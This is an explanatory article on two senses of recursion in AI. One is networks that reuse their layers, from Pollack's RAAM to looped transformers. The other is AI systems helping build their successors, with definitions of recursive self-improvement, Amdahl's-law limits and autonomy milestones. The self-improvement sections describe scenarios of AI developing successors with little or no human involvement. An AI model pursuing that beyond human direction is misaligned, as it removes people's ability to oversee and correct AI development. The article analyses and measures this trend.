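# Recursive neural networks and AI that builds AI: two routes to faster capability progress

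## What is recursive in a network and what is recursive in research

A procedure is recursive when it takes its own output as its next input. Artificial intelligence has two such procedures. The first is inside a neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI systems. A recursive network passes numbers through a set of learned operations, then passes the result through the same operations again, and each pass takes a fraction of a second. The second is in research, where a company trains an AI system, its staff use that system to help build the next one, and the next one helps build its own successor, with each round taking months.

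Advocates credit both recursive networks and AI that builds AI with speeding up AI progress. The shared idea of recursion makes them easy to confuse, but neither depends on the other. For decades, engineers designed networks that reuse their layers, with no help from AI. A research agent (a language model that uses tools to plan, code, run and interpret experiments over many steps) can work only on networks that have no repetition in them. The two overlap only in particular cases, such as when an agent finds a better way to build a recursive network.

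### Layers, parameters and operations

A neural network is a long calculation divided into layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers h by a table of numbers W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple function f to each result, which gives a new list h′ = f(Wh + b). The function f can't be a straight line, because then any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The entries of W and b are the network's parameters, or weights, and large models have billions of them, according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*.

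A program, not a person, sets these values during training. It runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error, and moves all of them a tiny step in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

Most language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its hidden state. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from other tokens to each hidden state, and a small feed-forward network then processes each state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

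An ordinary transformer runs its whole stack of layers once for every token it writes. A looped transformer also repeats layers within a single token, passing the hidden state through the same block several times before it outputs anything. Some reports attribute this technique to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Older designs apply one learned function repeatedly. A recurrent neural network applies it along a sequence, carrying a hidden state from each step to the next. A recursive neural network, in the strict sense, applies it up a tree, for example joining words into phrases and phrases into a sentence. In loose usage, "recursive" covers any network that reapplies its own layers.

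Reuse is attractive because parameters and operations are separate costs. Parameters occupy memory, and a chip must store them and move them to where the arithmetic happens. Operations consume computing time and electricity. In a plain stack of layers the two rise together, since each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Looping breaks that link. Suppose each layer has one million parameters, and leave aside the extra arithmetic of attention:

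| Network | Parameters | Operations per token | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, run once | 4 million | 8 million | 4 |
| The same four layers, run three times | 4 million | 24 million | 12 |
| Twelve different layers, run once | 12 million | 24 million | 12 |

The middle network has a loop count of three, the number of times the shared block runs for one token. Its effective depth, the number of layer applications a token passes through, is twelve. It does as much arithmetic as the twelve-layer network but stores a third as many parameters. Whether it performs as well has to be tested, because the same learned values must work at three different points in the calculation. The memory saving is also only partial, because a transformer keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens so that attention can refer back to them, and this store grows with the loop count unless the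 designers share it between passes.

### From data to a finished model

Architecture is only one part of producing a frontier model, a model at the leading edge of general capability. The work overlaps in practice, but it has roughly these parts:

| Step | What developers do | Where AI can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect, clean and select text, code and images | Filtering, labelling, writing synthetic examples |
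| Architecture | Choose the kinds of layer, their number and how they connect | Proposing variants, coding and testing them at small scale |
| Pretraining | Train the network to predict the next token across a vast body of data | Writing and debugging training code, watching runs for failures |
| Reinforcement learning | Let the model attempt tasks and adjust its parameters towards attempts that score well | Building practice environments, grading attempts |
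| Evaluation | Test capability and safety | Writing tests, grading answers, analysing results |
| Chips | Design processors and the low-level routines that run on them | Chip design, faster routines |

Some of this is already routine. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, with participants from the leading companies. Developers at these companies were using language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, jobs that once needed human judgement. One participant had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. These anecdotes show that developers use AI to build AI, but not how much sooner the next model arrived as a result.

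Toner and colleagues divide AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI systems, into four levels of increasing difficulty: software and hardware engineering; running experiments; ideation, which means proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them; and strategy and leadership, which includes deciding what to work on. In January 2026 they knew of benchmarks for the first two levels but none for the last two. Forecasters may therefore learn late how well AI can handle strategy and leadership, which full automation requires. By November 2026 AI could do at least some ideation. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

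*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes better products from a better research process. An agent that speeds up a training routine makes training cheaper, but doesn't make the research that found the speed-up more efficient. On this account, recursion starts when agents work on the research process itself. The distinction is not quite that sharp, because faster routines may also make the agents cheaper to run, so a better product can also improve the process. Still, it explains how a company can automate much of its engineering without getting better at automating it.

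### Two yardsticks of progress

Claims about the pace of progress require a measure of capability that still works after models have mastered earlier tests. One such measure is a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

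The ECI uses a statistical model in which each AI model has an unknown capability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and steepness α. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so an AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about one half. Fitting all the known scores at once gives values for every C and D, and AI models tested on both an old and a new benchmark put the two on one scale.

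However, a point on the scale has no natural meaning. A ten-point rise does not correspond to a fixed amount of extra useful work or of researchers' time saved. The index also shares the flaws of the benchmarks it combines. If developers train towards popular benchmarks, the score can rise faster than ability on other tasks.

The time horizon has a more tangible unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the agents' success rate as tasks get longer and finds the task length at which the curve crosses a stated rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes. Its horizon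 at 80% would be shorter, so a horizon figure means little without its success rate.

Toner and colleagues found the steadiness of METR's trend unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts. They also note that such tests tend to leave out "messy" tasks, which have a vague specification, a lot of background to absorb, other people to deal with, or no clear test of success. Much research is messy in this sense, so a long horizon on tidy software tasks is weaker evidence of the ability to run a research programme than one might think from the number of hours. Horizon estimates are also unreliable when they go much beyond the longest tasks in the test set.

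Neither yardstick shows whether a steeper line comes from more computing power, more staff, better ideas or help from AI. Algorithmic efficiency, or how much less compute a given level of capability needs than before, is a closer measure of research output. Toner and colleagues report that some companies have begun to track a version of it internally.

### Assistance, acceleration and a loop that sustains itself

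The best-known account of recursion in research comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. This is now usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems then make the next round of improvements. A July note by two METR researchers (METR, 2026) found that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to model improvement, others only for feedback strong enough to keep the growth rate rising, and others only for growth with no human involvement. The researchers stopped using RSI as a technical term and instead ask whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

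The laboratories differ in the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves RSI for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) quotes Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of that piece, contrasting this "maximalist" version with a looser, "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity begins to compound. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report of September 2026, says that, according to Elon Musk, each of xAI's Grok models is built by the one before it, though not yet automatically. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely.

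Companies also announce milestones for delegated work. When Anthropic describes its model Claude as "leading" a piece of research, it means that Claude can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. OpenAI's "research intern" carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. A company could reach either milestone without its research compounding.

Definitions of RSI vary just as widely outside the companies. AISI applies the term to full automation with no human intervention. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires a compounding loop, in which the improved system makes further improvements. *ReSI* (2026) adopts a distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that is stricter about what must improve. Each version has to be better at optimising the versions after it, which rules out a program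 that only gets better within a fixed algorithm.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October paper for RAND, a US policy research organisation, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) count AI systems that begin contributing to their own improvement as RSI and offer a taxonomy of the relevant activity. This definition is so broad that evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another. It helps to distinguish three claims, each harder to establish than the one before: that AI assists AI research, that this assistance speeds up progress, and that the speed-up sustains itself.

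Assistance is well documented. Several frontier laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code, as Sarma and colleagues note.

Acceleration does not follow automatically. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 4% of the original project time, but the other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole project goes about 1.6 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Uplift is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it, so here it is ten for the coding and about 1.6 for the project. Uplift can also fall below one, and Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down. Sarma and colleagues judged it unclear how much AI was accelerating AI research, partly because laboratories do not systematically report what share of the work AI does or how much of a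 model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. The most direct estimate since then is from November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. However, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

A faster pace alone does not make a loop self-sustaining. Suppose people alone need twelve months to produce a new generation of model, and each generation improves capability by the same amount. If AI help cuts the time by a third in each round, the intervals are 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months and keep shrinking, which is an intelligence explosion until progress reaches some physical limit. If AI help saves four months in the first round, but each later round saves half as much time as the one before, the intervals are 12,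 8, 6 and 5 months and level off at four, leaving progress three times as fast as it began. Both series start with a drop from twelve months to eight, so an observer who has seen only that drop cannot tell which one is under way.

The strict definitions tend to conflate how much human work remains with how strong the feedback is. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. The essay finds ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion, but grants that weak recursion could bring faster capability gains than any so far. Conversely, Toner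 and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI R&D grows steadily more automated but capabilities still plateau because the research yields too little to drive the next round.

Autonomy comes in degrees, and Cunningham quotes three milestones for it from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. At adequacy, AI systems could just barely keep a field producing with no people in it. At parity, removing the AI would slow the field more than removing all the humans. At supremacy, the field would speed up if the humans left.

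## Tree-structured and recurrent networks, 1986 to 2017

Networks that reuse their own weights are decades older than the looped transformer, and researchers first wanted them for language. The plain neural networks that spread after 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised the training method called backpropagation, take a fixed number of inputs, but sentences vary in length. A designer could reserve forty slots and fill the unused ones with blanks, but each slot would have its own weights, so what the network learned about "good" in the third slot would not apply when the word appeared in the ninth.

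Sentences also have nested structure. Socher, Lin and colleagues (2011) point out in *Parsing Natural Scenes and Natural Language with Recursive Neural Networks* that a noun phrase can contain a relative clause that contains another noun phrase. Grammar sets no limit on how often this happens. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) asked how a system with fixed resources could handle such open-ended structure. The common answer was to learn one function that combines two lists of numbers into one list of the same length, and to apply it as often as the sentence requires.

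### Packing a tree into a fixed list of numbers

Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), first presented in 1988 and better known from a 1990 journal article, consists of two small networks. The compressor turns two lists of k numbers into one list of k numbers, and the reconstructor turns that list back into two. Brandeis University's *High-Capacity Recursive Neural Coding* uses the tree (E (F G)) as an example. The compressor first combines F and G into a code *a*, then combines E and *a* into a code *b*, which represents the whole tree. To decode the tree, the reconstructor recovers E and *a* from *b*, then F and G from *a*.

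The two networks are trained together to reproduce their input. Some of that input comes from the half-trained compressor, so the training data change whenever the weights do. In *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory*, Pollack (1988) had no proof that this process converges. He argued that because the codes for single words never change, the codes for pairs of words should stabilize first, then the codes for pairs of pairs. He also required more precision for inner codes (an error below 0.05 per number, against 0.2 for words), because errors carry over from each round of decoding to the next.

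Pollack's first experiment used codes of ten numbers and seven small grammatical trees. Phrases of the same type received similar codes, although nothing in the training data named the types. The network did not generalise far. *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* reports that it could represent only 32 new trees. A larger RAAM encoded statements of the form "X loved Y" with four possible names, and a separate network learned to swap lover and loved directly on the codes. It trained on 12 of the 16 combinations and got the other four right. The experiments showed in principle, though only on toy problems, that neural networks could represent structure built out of parts, which critics at the time had denied.

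A RAAM's code for a tree has to keep enough information to rebuild the entire tree, even if the user only wants to know one thing about it. Goller and Kuchler (1996), in *Learning task-dependent distributed representations by backpropagation through structure*, dropped that requirement. They trained the codes only for the task at hand, classifying logical formulas, and reported better results than earlier methods.

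### The composition rule, worked by hand

The simplest recursive neural network, in the strict sense, uses this rule:

p = tanh(W[c1; c2] + b)

Here c1 and c2 are the lists for the two children, [c1; c2] is the two lists joined end to end, and p is the list for the parent. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If each list has two numbers, W has two rows of four weights and b has two constants.

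Take "not very good", with the grouping (not (very good)). Let the first number in each list stand roughly for how positive the phrase is. Real networks learn all their values, but suppose that training has produced these:

- not = (−1.5, 0), very = (0, 1), good = (0.5, 0)
- first row of W = (1, 0.5, 1, 0), second row of W = (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), and b = (0, 0)

| Merge | [c1; c2] | W[c1; c2] + b | p |
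|---|---|---|---|
| very + good | (0, 1, 0.5, 0) | (1.00, 0.50) | (0.76, 0.46) |
| not + (very good) | (−1.5, 0, 0.76, 0.46) | (−0.74, 0.23) | (−0.63, 0.23) |

"Very good" comes out more positive than "good", and "not very good" comes out negative. Both merges use the same eight weights in W and the same two constants in b. A 30-word sentence would need 29 merges but use the same ten parameters, plus the list of numbers for each word.

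Such a network is trained with backpropagation through structure. If the answer at the top of the tree is wrong, the training program works out how the error depends on W at the top merge, then passes the error down through W to the two children. Half of the resulting list belongs to "not" and half to "very good". The second half continues down to the lower merge, which also used W. The program adds the corrections to W from both merges, then changes the weights once.

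Goller (1999), in *Learning Search-Control Heuristics for Automated Deduction Systems with Folding Architecture Networks*, trained networks of this family to rate the intermediate formulas in a search for mathematical proofs, so that the theorem prover Setheo could try the promising ones first. The training data came from 300 easy problems in group theory. Of 19 problems that Setheo had failed to solve within 80 seconds, the guided version solved 17, in 2.9 seconds on average. A version with hand-built support for equations also solved 17, but took 5.5 seconds. Goller conceded that mathematicians regard such problems as trivial.

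### Learning the tree as well

An English sentence doesn't come with its structure already marked, as a logical formula does. Richard Socher, who later co-founded a company working on AI that improves AI, and his colleagues at Stanford trained a network to find the tree as well. Their 2011 system scored each candidate parent p by multiplying it by one more row of learned weights. The basic procedure scored every pair of neighbours, merged the highest-scoring pair, and repeated until one item was left. For sentences, the system searched more thoroughly and kept the best candidate for each stretch of words. Training raised the total score of the correct tree above the scores of wrong ones.

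On short sentences from the Wall Street Journal, the network scored 90.29% on a standard measure of correct bracketing, compared with 91.63% for the widely used Berkeley parser. The same algorithm also merged regions of photographs into objects and objects into scenes. It labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, while the best earlier methods reached 77.5%. Recursion contributed little to this labelling accuracy, since a single layer with no merging did only about 2% worse.

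Socher and colleagues also classified the photographs as city, countryside or seaside, with 88.1% accuracy when they averaged the lists from every node of the tree but only 71.0% when they used the top list alone. The drop exposes a weakness of the whole approach. The top list is meant to summarise everything beneath it, but it has a fixed number of values, and much of the detail was lost on the way up.

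### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

A second weakness of the worked example is that it handles "not" by subtracting, so any phrase after "not" becomes more negative. If bad = (−0.5, 0), the rule gives "not bad" a first number of tanh(−1.5 − 0.5) = −0.96, which is far more negative than the −0.5 for "bad" itself. A longer list of numbers lets the network partly compensate, but the two children still affect each other only through the squashing function.

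Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, added terms that multiply the children's numbers together. Their recursive neural tensor network (RNTN) computes

p = tanh([c1; c2]ᵀ V [c1; c2] + W[c1; c2] + b)

where V is a stack of tables, one for each number in p, holding a weight for every pair of input numbers. Suppose that one entry of V adds 2.5 times the product of the children's first numbers. For "not bad" the product is −1.5 × −0.5 = 0.75, so the total rises from −2 to about −0.1 and the phrase ends up close to neutral. "Not very good" stays firmly negative. As with W, every merge uses the same V.

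To train the network, the team built a new dataset from film reviews. A parser split 11,855 sentences into trees containing 215,154 distinct phrases, and three crowd workers rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. Earlier datasets had one label per sentence, with no indication of which words were responsible for the sentiment. The new labels provided a correction at every node of the tree. The team trained on 8,544 sentences, tuned on 1,101 and tested on 2,210, leaving out neutral sentences for the positive/negative task.

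| Model | Five classes, all phrases | Five classes, whole sentences | Positive/negative, whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on single words | 67.2% | 41.0% | 81.8% |
| Support vector machine on single words | 64.3% | 40.7% | 79.4% |
| Naive Bayes on word pairs | 71.0% | 41.9% | 83.1% |
| Average of word vectors | 73.3% | 32.7% | 80.1% |
| Plain recursive network | 79.0% | 43.2% | 82.4% |
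| Recursive network with a matrix for every word | 78.7% | 44.4% | 82.9% |
| RNTN | 80.7% | 45.7% | 85.4% |

The main result was a rise in positive/negative accuracy from the previous best of about 80% to 85.4%. Much of that gain came from the labels rather than the network. Naive Bayes on word pairs, a simple counting method that doesn't use trees, reached 83.1% with the new data and beat the plain recursive network. Scores in the all-phrase column are also inflated for every model, because most short phrases are neutral and easy to classify.

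Tests on negation gave the clearest evidence that the tensor helped. When the team negated positive sentences, the RNTN correctly switched to a negative rating in 71.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the plain recursive network and 19.0% for a model based on word pairs. That test had only 21 sentences, of which the RNTN got 15 right. On negated negative sentences, where the right answer is "less negative", the scores were 81.8%, 45.5% and 27.3%, in the same order. Extra parameters alone don't explain the gap, since the plain network got worse when the team gave it longer word vectors. The paper later won the Association for Computational Linguistics' ten-year Test of Time award.

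### Recurrent networks and the trouble with long chains

A recurrent neural network applies the same rule without any grammar:

h_t = tanh(W[h_(t−1); x_t] + b)

The hidden state h_(t−1) summarises everything read so far, x_t is the next word, and h_t is the new summary. A recurrent network therefore follows a tree in which every merge adds one word, so "not very good" becomes ((not very) good). Goller's tree networks turn into simple recurrent networks when each node may have at most one child.

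The chain needs no parser, but it is deep. In a perfectly balanced tree of 32 words, each word is five merges from the top. In a chain of the same length, information from the first word must pass through 31 merges after the first state to reach the end. Depth matters because the error signal travels the same route backwards during training, and each step multiplies it by another factor.

Consider a hidden state of one number with weight w. A tiny change in h_(t−1) changes h_t by w(1 − h_t²) times as much. With w = 1.2 and a state of 0.5, the factor is 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. With a state near 0.29 it is about 1.1. Neither looks alarming until it repeats:

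| Factor per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | about 13,800 |

If each step back multiplies the gradient by 0.9, a word fifty steps back has almost no influence on how the weights change, so the network can't learn that the word mattered. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem, called the vanishing gradient, in his 1991 thesis. If the factor is 1.1, the gradient explodes, and one update can wreck the weights. Capping the size of each update is a crude fix for explosion, but it can't restore a gradient that has vanished.

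Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's long short-term memory (LSTM), from 1997, adds a second state, the cell c, which the network updates mostly by addition. In the form that became standard a few years later, the update is

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

and the visible state is h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t). The candidate g_t is new content, computed much as a plain recurrent network would compute it. The gates f_t, i_t and o_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates afresh at every step from the current word and the previous state. They control how much of the old cell to keep, how much new content to write and how much to show.

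Along the direct path from one cell to the next, each step now multiplies the signal by f_t, without the repeated multiplication by w or the squashing. If the network sets f_t to 0.99, 61% of the signal remains after fifty steps, as in the middle row of the table. If it sets f_t near zero, it discards the old content, which is useful when a new sentence begins. Gating lets the network learn what to carry over a long distance, but a forget gate stuck at 0.9 still loses the signal as fast as before.

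### Did the trees help?

In 2015 Kai Sheng Tai, Socher and Christopher Manning combined the two lines of work in the Tree-LSTM. It has a cell at every node of the tree and a separate forget gate for each child, so a parent node can keep most of "very good" and little of "the film was". On the sentiment treebank's five-class task, it scored 51.0% on whole sentences, compared with 46.4% for an LSTM that processed the words left to right and 49.1% for one that processed them in both directions.

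The Tree-LSTM beat the best chain-structured network by about two points. Word vectors trained beforehand on a large body of text made a bigger difference. Without them, the same Tree-LSTM scored 43.9%, below the RNTN of two years earlier.

In the same year, Jiwei Li and colleagues compared trees with chains on several tasks, keeping conditions as equal as they could. Trees helped mainly where a task depended on words far apart, such as identifying how two nouns in a long sentence relate. Even there, a chain could do about as well if it first cut the sentence at punctuation marks and processed the pieces separately. In 2018 Haoyue Shi and colleagues replaced grammatical trees with trivial ones, including balanced trees that ignore grammar, and found similar or better results on ten tasks. This suggests that trees had helped partly by shortening the path from each word to the output, which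 requires no knowledge of syntax.

### Why the transformer displaced both

In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. It shortened the path between distant words further, because attention connects any two words in a single layer. The error signal between them therefore passes through the same number of layers however far apart they are.

Training speed mattered at least as much. A recurrent network cannot compute hidden state h_500 until it has computed h_499, so a text of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 sequential steps. A twelve-layer transformer processes all 1,000 positions together in each layer, so it needs only twelve sequential stages. This works in training because the whole text is already known, and the model blocks each position from using later ones.

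A transformer compares every token with every other, which takes a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens, so in this respect it does more arithmetic than recurrent or tree-structured networks. But graphics processors are most efficient when they multiply one large table of weights by thousands of lists of numbers at once, as they can with a transformer. A recurrent network requires many small multiplications in strict order, which leaves much of the chip idle. Tree-structured networks use the chip even less efficiently, because every sentence has a different shape and the merges in different sentences rarely line up. They also need a parser, which makes mistakes and may not exist for a given language, whereas a transformer can train on raw text.

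Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger transformer in three and a half days on eight graphics processors and set a new record for English-to-German translation. The same efficiency then let developers train far larger models on far more text. Recurrent networks were too slow on the available hardware to be trained at that scale, so the transformer's success is only weak evidence that reusing a function is a poor way to process language.

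A drawback of the change was that depth no longer grew with the input. In a tree or a chain, the function runs more times on a longer input. The 2017 transformer has a fixed depth, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a long deduction. Looped transformers reuse the same function again, but through the layers instead of along the sentence, which is the only one of the two that keeps training parallel.

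## Transformers that reuse their layers, 2018 to 2025

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the transformer's stack of different layers with one layer that runs several times, reusing the same weights. Two of the transformer's inventors helped design this version, a year after the original appeared.

Sharing weights across layers suits tasks that repeat an operation. To add up a row of numbers, a standard transformer might do the first addition in one layer and the next in a later layer. Those layers have separate weights, so the network has to learn addition more than once. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) argues that this relearning causes poor data efficiency and failures on new combinations of familiar steps. A shared layer has to learn addition only once, though the paper notes that weight sharing can limit a network's capacity.

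The Universal Transformer beat the standard transformer on a range of algorithmic and language tasks. It set a record on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. In English-to-German translation, it scored 0.9 points higher than the standard transformer on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations.

### A learned stopping rule

Some words need more processing than others, so a fixed number of passes wastes work. Alex Graves had proposed adaptive computation time (ACT) in 2016 to address this in recurrent networks, and Dehghani and colleagues applied it to each position in the text. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that a small trained function outputs a halting probability after every pass. The program adds up these probabilities and stops processing that position when the total crosses a threshold or the number of passes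 reaches a maximum.

Suppose the threshold is just under 1 and the function outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total goes 0.2, 0.7, 1.1, so the third pass is the last. The final state is an average of all three states, weighted by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 so that the weights sum to 1. Averaging makes the rule trainable because the output changes smoothly with the halting probabilities, whereas an abrupt choice between two and three passes would give no gradient.

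Training on prediction error alone does not penalise extra passes, so ACT adds a "ponder cost" that rises with the number of passes. The designers have to set the size of this cost by hand. If it is too high, the network stops almost at once, and if it is too low, the network always runs to the maximum number of passes. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts this scheme with its own simpler one, which trains on the final output only.

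### Solving for the end of the loop

If a layer f runs repeatedly on the same input x, its state z may settle until another pass no longer changes it. In 2019 Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced deep equilibrium models, which solve directly for this fixed point, the state z* that satisfies z* = f(z*, x).

If f(z, x) = 0.5z + x and x = 1, applying f repeatedly from z = 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, while solving z = 0.5z + 1 gives 2 directly. Training also requires knowing how a small change in x affects the result. Differentiating both sides of z = 0.5z + x with respect to x gives dz/dx = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, without any record of the intermediate steps. Ordinary backpropagation has to store every pass, whereas a deep equilibrium model needs a constant amount of memory for training, however many steps the solver takes. With a real layer, the solver also has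 to iterate, but it can choose steps that approach the solution faster than reapplying the layer would.

The state does not always settle. If 1.5 replaces 0.5, the equation still has a solution, −2, but repeating the calculation from zero gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keeps growing. Most later looped transformers went back to running a chosen number of passes, and their designers looked for other ways to keep the state stable.

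### What loops can compute

An ordinary transformer with enough layers can compute anything that a looped transformer with a fixed number of loops can, because copying the shared weights into every layer makes the two networks do identical arithmetic. The looped transformer's theoretical advantage is over an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, and it comes from being able to add loops as a problem grows.

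Angeliki Giannou and colleagues proved in 2023 that a 13-layer transformer run in a loop can act as a small general-purpose computer. The input holds a program and its data. Each pass carries out one instruction, writes the result back and moves on to the next, so a longer calculation needs more passes but no more parameters. *Looped World Models* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists gradient descent, Newton's method and dynamic programming among the algorithms that looped transformers can run in this way.

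The proof relies on hand-chosen weights and doesn't show that training would find them. It also requires that the data fit into the input and that attention be sharp enough to pick out a single memory location.

Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues (2025) studied problems that need depth but few parameters. One is combining a list of shuffles of five cards into a single shuffle. A network can merge neighbouring shuffles, reducing eight to four, then two, then one. Every round uses the same operation, so a single layer can combine n shuffles in about log₂ n loops, or about ten loops for a thousand shuffles. If a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can do this for lists of every length. The team also proved that a looped model can simulate T steps of chain of thought, the intermediate text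 that a reasoning model writes before its answer, in T loops. These proofs, too, show only that suitable weights exist. The first also needs more loops for longer lists, so it doesn't apply to a model that always stops after four loops.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result about chains of facts. In their construction, the state first records which items are connected by a single link. Each loop then joins pairs of known routes end to end, so the state covers routes of up to two links, then four, then eight. A looped transformer can therefore find a route of D links in about log₂ D loops, compared with about D steps for methods that follow one link at a time. The construction needs a hidden state that widens with the number of items, attention in both directions and an on/off threshold, none of which matches their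 language models. They add that the theorem alone doesn't explain why those models performed well.

Experiments with trained networks give some independent support. Lu and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2023), whose looped transformers matched standard ones at learning from examples in the prompt while using less than a tenth of the parameters.

### A looped core between entry and exit layers

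Until 2025, most of this evidence came from small models. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. It has three parts. Two entry layers, the prelude P, turn the text x into a list of numbers e for each token. Four core layers, R, run in a loop. Two exit layers, the coda C, turn the final state into probabilities for the next token:

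e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

output = C(s_r)

Here r is the loop count. The core receives e at every pass. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which uses the data at each step to compute the direction of the next move. The random start is meant to make the core reach a similar result from any starting state, and in their tests it did.

The model's effective depth is 2 + 4r + 2:

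| Loop count | Effective depth | Different layers stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 16 | 68 | 8 |
| 32 | 132 | 8 |
| 64 | 260 | 8 |

The team drew a new loop count at random for each batch of training text so that the model would work at many depths. The average was about 32, with most draws lower and a few much higher. All the processors used the same count at any one time, because otherwise those with fewer loops would have had to wait for the rest.

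Backpropagating through 32 loops would require storing the intermediate results of 128 core layers. The team backpropagated through only the last eight loops, which kept memory use constant regardless of the loop count. Engineers had long used this shortcut, called truncated backpropagation, on recurrent networks. The entry layers still received corrections because their output, e, feeds into each of the last eight loops.

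The first two full-scale training runs failed. In the first, the loops mixed the tokens together until every token had the same hidden state. The second run recovered from this, but the core learned not to use the state from the previous pass, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. The third run succeeded with a lower learning rate and a different arrangement of normalisation steps, which keep the numbers in a steady range.

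To separate the effect of looping from that of the data, the team trained a twin without recurrence on the first 180 billion tokens:

| Model | Training tokens | SciQ (science facts) | ARC-Easy (school science) | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without loops | 180 billion | 73.2% | 46.4% | 2.2% |
| Looped model, 32 loops | 180 billion | 80.6% | 53.6% | 10.2% |
| Looped model, 1 loop | 180 billion | 54.1% | 34.0% | 0.2% |
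| Looped model, 32 loops | 800 billion | 93.5% | 69.9% | 42.1% |
| Looped model, 1 loop | 800 billion | 47.1% | 34.9% | 0.0% |

The largest relative gain was in mathematics. When run with only one loop, the model hardly improved between the two checkpoints, so nearly everything it learned after 180 billion tokens depended on repeating the loop. Comparison with the twin rules out the training data as the explanation, but not the extra computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training the looped model took about as many operations as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

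By that standard, the final scores were modest. The model roughly matched the first OLMo-7B, an openly documented model with twice the parameters, but a later 7B OLMo scored 66.2% on the same maths test after training on four trillion tokens. The looped model was trained on far less data, in an untested mixture, and the team had the resources for only one full run.

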